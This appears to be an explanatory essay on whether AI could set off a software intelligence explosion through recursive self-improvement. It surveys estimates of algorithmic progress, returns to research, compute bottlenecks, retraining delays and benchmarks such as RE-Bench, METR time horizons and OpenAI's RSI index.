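Later estimates try to cover more than pretraining. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from METR's time horizon, defined here as the length of software task that a model completes half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the paper's model, its growth rate is proportional to the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

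Comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, gives an estimate of how time horizon grows with compute. Models in a family share nearly the same methods, so differences between them come mostly from compute. A single slope fitted the 30 results well, although most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The growth that compute does not explain counts as algorithmic progress, which comes to a factor of about 3.5 a year.

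Cunningham and colleagues list the 3.5-times gain as an estimate for all of training, including the stages after pretraining. Epoch AI classes it as "mostly pre-training" because companies publish little about the compute they spend on later stages. The estimate may therefore miss much of what the companies achieved after pretraining.

Ho's best guess for the whole stack is about ten times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It is a judgement drawn from several studies, and he acknowledges that it is loose. It exceeds the 2024 figure mainly because it includes post-training, such as teaching a model to work through problems step by step. One analysis found that this change alone had the same effect on some benchmarks as roughly ten times the pretraining compute. Ho also draws on studies of newer models that measure progress with broad capability scores, whereas the 2024 study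 measured how well models predict text.

The choice of models can raise the figure further. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain for 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year. It draws a line through the models that reached a given capability with less compute than any earlier model. This measures how little compute a developer needs to match a level that someone has already reached. A latecomer can learn from the leader's outputs, but self-improvement depends on progress at the frontier, and those outputs don't show the leader how to build something better.

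Trend lines fitted to a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain in compute efficiency repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three estimates whose halving times are all between six and eight months. One comes from pretraining performance, another is a guess by Amodei, and the third comes from the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Since these are different quantities, their agreement is weaker support than three matching measurements of the same quantity would be.

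### Switching off the improvements one by one

If efficiency grew tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3 would have used its compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two networks don't look that different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They used a small (3.6-million-parameter) modern Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss.

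| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| Positional encoding (how the network tracks word order) | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 times |
| Normalisation (rescaling of signals inside the network) | After each step | Before each step | 1.87 times |
| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 times |
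| Learning-rate schedule (how the size of training steps changes) | Inverse square root | Linear or cosine | Under 1.05 times |

These savings are useful, but multiplied together they come to only a factor of about 5.5, and they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced after 2017. Multiplying the gains from separate changes, including the switch from an LSTM to an early Transformer, gave a prediction that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the actual figure was 7.9. Removing one part from a system designed around it can exaggerate that part's contribution. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T.

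Three other sources of progress were too hard to test at this size, so their estimates come from earlier research. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might add a factor of two. Better data might add a factor of three, and better ways of splitting text into tokens might add a factor of about 1.6. Even with all of these, the total gain for small models is less than a hundredfold.

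### Gains that grow with compute

Next, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains depend on the size of the training run. They trained modern Transformers, "retro" Transformers with four older components, and LSTMs, each at many sizes. The largest Transformers had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTMs about 20 million. For each type of network, they fitted the usual scaling law, in which a larger exponent means loss falls faster as compute grows.

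The modern and retro Transformers had exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, so almost all of the newer components' advantage is the same for small runs as for large ones. The LSTMs had an exponent of only 0.067, so they fall further behind as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to bring the loss within 3.4 of its floor, and 29 times as much to bring it within 2.5.

Setting the two losses equal shows that the advantage grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

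Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose benefit depended on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws suggesting that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study from DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2020 advice wasted little compute in small training runs but more and more as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this waste from the published formulas, without training new models.

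They then extended the curves to the training runs of 2023, which used about 10^22 arithmetic operations. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction gives a 3.7-fold gain, and all the other improvements together give a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, they give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same.

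That leaves a factor of 6.5 between their total and the 2024 study's 22,000, which better data or many small innovations might explain. For runs of 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold. Under Moore's law, computer chips improve about 32-fold in a decade.

The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and the extrapolation covers roughly five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by up to 25 per cent in either direction would give totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 operations. Developers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly any learning to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study leaves out post-training and everything invented after 2023.

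The finding that a few changes dominate is more robust than the estimate of total progress. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every sensitivity test. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago, reports the related finding that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

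### When the chips stop growing

The feedback condition is about what would happen if a company's staff and chips stayed fixed. Historically, though, compute grew about fourfold a year, and some of the measured progress came from that growth.

If a developer adopts the Transformer and never improves it, but increases compute a thousandfold, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by another factor of about 15 on the exponents above. A study that uses LSTMs as its baseline would count this as algorithmic progress, although nobody has discovered anything. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. The same series is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so its growth rate measured against them is zero.

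If chips produced some of the gain, dividing the whole gain by research effort overstates the return to research. That part of the gain would disappear with fixed chips, so the return that matters for the self-improvement loop is lower.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual model, in which better algorithms multiply the value of any amount of compute, is wrong. They illustrate this with an extreme alternative, in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If capability worked this way, automated researchers could produce much better algorithms and still not improve the next model.

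But the same paper offers another explanation for the pattern. Companies knew that their compute would keep growing, so they looked for methods that would work well on larger computers and had little reason to look for the best use of a fixed amount of compute. If chips became scarce, or if a company asked its AI systems to improve themselves on the chips they already had, research might turn to methods for smaller runs. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change.

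The reply is plausible, but there is little historical evidence for or against it, because no leading company has worked for years on a fixed amount of compute. Academic groups, which have long worked on small budgets, come closest. Progress at small scale was slow, though it attracted far less effort. A more encouraging sign is that capabilities kept improving in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the likelier explanation. If so, companies may still be able to improve their models on fixed chips, as long as better data doesn't itself require more compute.

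In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought raised the possibility that each increase in compute gave researchers a new set of easy discoveries, because nobody had designed algorithms for that scale before. On fixed hardware, researchers would not get these new sets, and returns to research could diminish faster than in the past.

### Chess and other software

The return to research relates progress to the effort behind it. A return of 0.8 means that when effort doubles, efficiency eventually rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In the simplest case of a fully automated laboratory, the self-improvement loop accelerates if the return is above one.

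The best data come from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Its code is public, and so are the tests its developers run on every proposed change. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used Stockfish's history from 2013 to 2024. They converted each improvement's gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests.

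Dividing one growth rate by the other gives only a rough answer, so Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* fits Jones's equation with added random variation and allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network. The central estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.54 to 1.12, so the return is probably below one but could be above it.

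For four other kinds of software, they had only an average growth rate in efficiency over several years. They measured effort by the number of different authors publishing on the subject:

| Software | What became more efficient | Central return |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Use of training compute | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Use of training data | 1.6 |
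| Linear programming (a standard method of planning and scheduling) | Solving time | 1.1 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | Solving time | 3.5 |

All four central estimates are above one, but none significantly. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Each estimate updates a broad prior with a single data point, so nobody can check how well the model fits. Epoch AI therefore gives more weight to the chess result.

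Returns to research seem unusually high in software. Even the lowest of these figures is high compared with the return for the United States economy as a whole, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found to be about 0.32. Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25.

Before using a measure of effort, a researcher should check that it explains progress better than a model in which effort has no effect. Erdil and colleagues found that in many cases no available measure passes this test. Software progress is often so smooth that researchers can't tell from the record alone how much would have happened with fewer people.

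### The estimate for AI software

Forethought defines the return as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. When both grow at steady rates, this equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of total research. Eth and Davidson start from the figures above and give the most weight to image recognition, as the field closest to modern AI. They also mention an unpublished analysis by Epoch AI that suggested a return at least as high for language models.

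As a further check, Eth and Davidson looked at algorithms in general. A survey of many types of algorithm found a median improvement of 28 per cent a year on problems with large amounts of data. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year between 1970 and 2014. The ratio of the two rates is about four, though Eth and Davidson warn against taking it too seriously. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, so the number of programmers is a poor measure of the effort that went into finding them.

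Eth and Davidson then adjust for gains that training efficiency doesn't measure. Post-training and faster ways of running models might raise the return by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is a return of about one to four.

Both adjustments are judgements that raise the estimated return, and they may raise it too much. A calculation that includes the gains from post-training should also include the growth of the workforce that produces them, which a count of authors may not capture.

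The adjustment in the other direction, for fixed hardware, is just as rough. Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2. They give no central value, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is one. Ho thinks they used too slow a rate of progress, and that correcting it would raise the estimated return severalfold. He also thinks such models leave out how much progress depends on larger training runs, and that including this would lower the estimate. On balance, he came to see an explosion on fixed chips as less likely than before.

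### How fast did research effort grow?

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the return to research depends entirely on how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that growth by averaging the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending.

Staff at leading AI companies grew by an estimated factor of two to three each year, and the world's supply of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. The division of spending between staff and compute is unknown, so this calculation assumes that it is equal and that experimental compute grew as fast as the supply of chips. If staff doubled each year, research effort grew by a factor of √(2 × 3.3), or 2.57, and the return is ln 3 / ln 2.57, or 1.16. If staff tripled, effort grew by a factor of 3.15 and the return is 0.96.

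Both figures for staff growth are within the published range, but the estimated return is above 1 with one figure and below 1 with the other. Settling even this part of the question would require accurate company records of personnel and spending, which are private.

The efficiency and staff figures also cover different periods. The threefold gain in efficiency comes from models released by many organisations between 2012 and 2023. The staff figures come from a few companies between 2022 and 2025, when they were growing very quickly from a small base. The number of AI researchers worldwide surely grew more slowly than those companies' staff. If it grew by half each year, for example, the same threefold gain would give a return of 2.7. Erdil and colleagues describe this as a general problem. A study of chess programs could count only the people working on the leading programs, or everyone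 who works on game-playing software, and in a young field those two numbers grow at very different rates.

### People, chips and AI researchers

Even with better records, the steady rise in efficiency would fit many explanations, because researchers and experimental compute both grew every year. Eth and Davidson's main estimates attribute the rise to growth in the number of researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only research input that matters, and their model also fits the steady trends of 2019 to 2025. Under that assumption, a million automated researchers would not speed up progress without more chips, so software alone could not cause an explosion. The historical trend doesn't distinguish between the two models because it contains no long period in which only one input grew.

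The Stockfish figures have the same problem. Each test requires a programmer's idea and a lot of computing time, so the return per test does not show what would happen if ideas became plentiful but computing time stayed scarce.

Counting researchers also assumes that they are all equally productive. A company that triples its staff may hire people with less experience than those it already had. Its research effort would then less than triple, and the true return would be higher than the calculated one. But if better software tools made each person more productive, effort grew faster than headcount and the true return is lower.

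Finally, these are returns to human research. To apply them to AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human and AI effort contribute to progress in the same way. This assumption might understate what AI can do, since thousands of copies of a model can share everything they learn. It might also overstate it, because copies of one model may keep producing the same ideas, while a new human researcher would bring different ones. In METR's experiments on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, AI agents found the first improvements with little effort, but their returns fell much faster than people's did.

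## Whether a fixed supply of chips would stop the loop

Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already has. Those researchers will have more ideas to test, and each test uses compute. If the number of researchers doubles every few months while the supply of chips stays the same, more and more of them will be waiting for compute to run their tests.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the limited supply of chips the best objection to an explosion driven by software alone, though the paper argues against it. Planning experiments carefully speeds up progress only until every chip is busy with a well-chosen one. After that, progress starts to slow down because later discoveries take more experiments than earlier ones.

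### Substitutes and complements

How serious the problem is depends on whether labour can replace experiments. If extra researchers can design one trial so well that it does the work of ten careless ones, labour and compute are substitutes. If all they can do is queue for the chips, the two are complements. Economists often describe the range between these extremes with the constant-elasticity production function:

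R = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. When labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-conscious company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and labour and compute both start at 1, so research effort is also 1. Labour then rises to 100 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and research effort becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98. In this second case, no amount of labour could raise research effort above 2, because the compute term in the denominator stays at 0.5.

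| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

The strength of the feedback changes as AI labour grows. At the start of the example, one per cent more labour adds 0.5 per cent to research effort at any value of σ. After the hundredfold increase, it adds 0.91 per cent if σ is 2 but only 0.01 per cent if σ is 0.5. A loop that looks strong at first could therefore weaken as AI labour becomes plentiful.

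Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a laboratory where AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers grows with algorithmic efficiency. If σ is above one, the return to research only has to be above one, as before. If σ is one, the return has to be above 1/(1 − γ). With a weight of one third on labour, as in the earlier calculation based on salaries, the return would have to be above three.

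If σ is below one, progress explodes only if β is negative, that is, if discoveries make further proportional gains easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to changing prices. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, so a company that could easily replace labour with compute should have bought far more compute per employee. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They took wages from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For compute, they used the rental price of the chips each company probably had.

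The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, halving the price of compute relative to labour leads a company to use about six times as much compute per researcher. This makes compute and labour strong substitutes, so a fixed supply of chips would not by itself stop explosive self-improvement.

They then replaced compute in their model with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. If the largest model and the company's research compute both grow tenfold, this number stays the same. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also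 rises.

In both calculations, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is measured per arithmetic operation, it was getting cheaper and the companies were buying much more of it, as buyers do with substitutes. If it is measured per frontier-sized experiment, its price was rising faster than wages and the companies kept paying, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

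The data give some support to the frontier version. If raw compute were the right measure, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. However, the inputs for the frontier version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so some of the close statistical fit is automatic.

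The estimate based on raw compute is also uncertain. A different way of calculating chip prices reduced it to 0.89, just below the critical value of one. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The whole analysis has 27 observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as equally good, so we can't tell from their estimates whether smarter researchers would need fewer experiments.

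### Where the chips go

Final training runs appear to use much less compute than experiments do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about a tenth went to the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to trial runs, generating training data, basic research and unreleased models.

The total comes from documents OpenAI showed investors, which included a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI inferred the cost of the final runs from details such as the size of the data centre. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, so the true share could easily be half or twice the estimate.

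Two smaller companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports, based on their stock market filings, that final runs took 22.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Both companies spent most of their compute budgets on other work, even though they can learn from what the leaders have already tried.

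These figures don't fit the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Their estimates would not be biased if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but it seems to change over time, which would bias them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

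The spending shows that companies value experiments highly, but not that they would be unable to make progress without them. A company with few researchers and plenty of chips will naturally use trial and error on problems it might otherwise solve by thinking harder. Even so, people who expect very fast progress also expect experiments to need a lot of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research, projects that the leading company will use 35 per cent of its compute for experiments and only 5 to 10 per cent to run its AI researchers.

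### Would experiments get cheaper?

The most important reply to the objection is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also train twice as many networks of a given capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is then again that returns to research exceed one, even if labour and experiments are perfect complements.

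For the loop to continue on a fixed supply of chips, training and running models must both become more efficient. Running finished models more efficiently lets the same chips support more automated researchers, but it doesn't reduce the compute each training experiment needs. If researchers and experiments are complements, whichever grows more slowly will limit the pace of progress.

The argument also assumes that experiments on models of a fixed capability stay useful, but in the frontier version they don't. An efficiency gain makes both the trial runs and the final model more capable, so the number of trial runs that resemble the final model stays the same.

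Against this, Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell over ten years, yet algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity close to zero. It is weaker evidence against moderate complementarity, because the number of researchers was growing, which may have partly made up for having fewer experiments.

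Companies can also learn from experiments much smaller than frontier training runs. Eth and Davidson of Forethought note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting which of two designs will work better at scale is harder, and small runs can greatly understate the benefit of changes like the Transformer.

Perfect extrapolation from runs a thousandth of the size would multiply the number of useful experiments by up to a thousand, but only once, so it would not change the condition for an explosion. To keep the loop accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs, so that each generation could use smaller runs than the last.

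Better choice of experiments has a similar limit. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find bugs before a run starts, pick more promising ideas, and stop a run once its result is clear. If one experiment in ten currently leads to an improvement, perfect selection would give at most ten times as many improvements from the same chips. The gain could be larger if better researchers also had better ideas. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median guess was six times, which is a large effect for a change within the range of human ability, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

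Experiments could also waste less chip capacity. Denain and Wu say that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. AI engineers could fix much of this quickly. But if an experiment uses a tenth of a chip's capacity, perfect engineering can make it at most ten times as fast.

Multiplied together, these gains could bring years of progress forward. But only the gain from experiments needing less compute grows automatically as algorithms become more efficient, so an explosion on fixed chips depends mainly on that gain or on researchers continuing to become more skilled. Companies could also shift to research that needs less compute, such as building better scaffolds.

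### How high is the ceiling?

If labour and compute are complements, a fixed supply of chips limits how fast research can go, and the main question is how high that limit is. Researchers at Epoch AI, quoted by Forethought, took an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. With equal weights on labour and compute, that value limits research to about five times its current pace. Forethought reports that estimates from the wider economy imply limits of between 2 and 100 times the current pace.

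Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI. The studies behind them often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Studies over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganise around the more plentiful input. Fast AI researchers might be able to reorganise in weeks rather than the years a factory may need.

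The note's main argument relies more on intuition. Forethought finds it implausible that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speedup would be less than thirtyfold. From this it infers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, and concludes that bottlenecks would probably matter only late in an explosion.

This depends on giving labour and compute equal weight. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 is 7.6 instead of 32. Even with equal weights, the gap between elasticities of 0.83 and 1 appears fairly early. A thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort about 32-fold if the elasticity is 1, but only about tenfold if it is 0.83.

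Forethought defined an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year on the same hardware, and tentatively put the chance of one despite these bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues consider the available estimates of how well labour and compute can substitute for each other inconclusive. To get better estimates, they suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute.

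In practice, the supply of chips is not fixed. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If labour became plentiful and compute remained the bottleneck, research effort would grow about as fast as experimental compute. Progress could still be rapid, but it would depend on new chips. Leading companies' compute can't grow faster than the world's supply indefinitely. With AI investment already approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI thinks speeding up chip production enough to keep up would require dramatic economic changes.

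### The months a training run takes

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, a company usually needs months to pretrain a new model before using it for research. In the meantime, the existing models can keep looking for improvements, but they don't become more capable from discoveries that won't be applied until the next pretraining run.

With 90-day runs, a company can train about four generations a year, one after another. If each generation's training method is twice as efficient as the last, efficiency rises 16-fold in a year. To reach Forethought's 100,000-fold increase in effective compute that way, each generation's method would have to be about 18 times as efficient as the last.

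A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its training runs. Eth and Davidson give the example of a company that does a two-month run and then makes its training method 30 times as efficient. It could finish the next run in a third of the time and still have ten times the effective compute. If runs began at 100 days and each took 80 per cent as long as the one before, any number of them would fit into 500 days. However, the gains used to shorten a run can't also be used to make the model more capable.

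Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a spreadsheet model to estimate how much retraining would delay an explosion. In the model, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion takes more than ten months in the 100-day case and more than seven in the 30-day case. The research note's theoretical analysis gives a smaller delay because it assumes that companies have already made their training runs very short by the time the explosion begins.

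Companies choose how long their training runs last, and if models went out of date within weeks, they would have good reason to choose shorter runs. Experiments also add to the delay, and an architecture that needs testing at large scale may need several long trials before the final run can start.

Some improvements require no new pretraining. Engineers can give an existing model a better scaffold or better prompts, or fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on a narrower set of examples. They can also make it run faster by storing its parameters with fewer digits, which lets it do more research in a day. According to Eth and Davidson, a single improvement made after pretraining often has the same effect in particular areas as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and occasionally about a hundredfold. Gains like these could keep the loop going between pretraining runs, but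 a new architecture or a better mix of pretraining data could only be used in the next run.

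## Tests of how well models do machine learning research

The estimates of feedback strength count a better model as extra research effort. Researchers can test directly whether a model does useful research by giving it a problem, a computer and a time limit, then measuring how good its solution is.

### From RE-Bench to PaperBench

METR's RE-Bench, an early example from 2024, scores solutions to open-ended machine learning engineering problems by how well they work. METR gave human experts and AI agents the same tasks and compared their scores at several equal time budgets. The agents scored higher on short budgets, but the experts overtook them on long ones.

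For the self-improvement loop, how the score rises with time matters more than the score itself. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent scores 0.6 after two hours and 0.7 after eight, while a person scores 0.2 and then 0.8. The last six hours add 0.1 to the agent's score and 0.6 to the person's. The agent is the better choice for a quick job, but the loop depends on what happens as a company adds more AI labour. If the agent's score levels off like this, a hundred times as many agent hours might bring little further progress.

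METR has since drawn similar curves for people working with AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours.

OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses a lighter set of 22, which the benchmark's creators recommend when computing power is limited. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that entrants win such competitions by preparing the data well and combining models, without changing the learning algorithm.

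OpenAI's PaperBench requires an agent to reproduce the results of published machine learning papers by writing the code from scratch. Each paper supplies the idea and the expected result, so the agent has to carry out the research but not decide what to investigate.

### Time horizons and their upper limit

METR's time horizon summarises results on many tasks in one number. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come from RE-Bench, from a suite called HCAST and from a set of shorter software problems. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as its length. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

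p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, b determines how sharply p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which p is one half.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

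The method becomes unreliable when a model can do almost all the tasks. METR (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. If b is 1 and the longest tasks take eight hours, a model with a 32-hour horizon would succeed at those tasks 80 per cent of the time, and a model with a 64-hour horizon would succeed 89 per cent of the time. With ten such tasks, doubling the horizon would add about one success, and a single faulty task could hide the difference. When METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

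The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, since a task that defeats some people is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally doesn't affect their growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which the available data can't rule out.

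Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't make it harder for AI by the same amount each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon can therefore keep doubling at a steady rate while growth in the underlying ability speeds up or slows down.

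METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

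Tasks like these are closer to real research, but measuring performance on them is harder. Having several experts spend weeks on each long task would be slow and expensive, so the human completion times depend more on estimates. Scoring can also require human judgment, because a computer can time a kernel but a person has to read a proposed evaluation and decide whether it is good.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

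OpenAI introduced its own measure, the RSI index, with the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. The index combines results on internal tasks based on real AI research. According to The Decoder, these tasks include debugging research systems, optimising kernels and training recipes, running machine learning experiments, and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, scored 57.9 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. The cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored between those two.

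Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to recursive self-improvement, points out that OpenAI did not publish the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. A score of 57.9 per cent is therefore not a pass rate, and it does not mean the model is more than halfway to improving itself. The 16.2-point gain could reflect a large improvement in kernels alone or a moderate one across all the tasks.

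The gap still suggests that one new generation of models was substantially better at work that the loop needs. But to use the gap to estimate feedback strength, researchers would need to know how much more research a company gets done for each extra point.

Companies also report on these abilities in system cards, the capability and safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the models Sol, Terra and Luna below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, although OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about self-improvement for two models it released in August. It assesses models at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that lets them think longest, to find the upper limit of their abilities.

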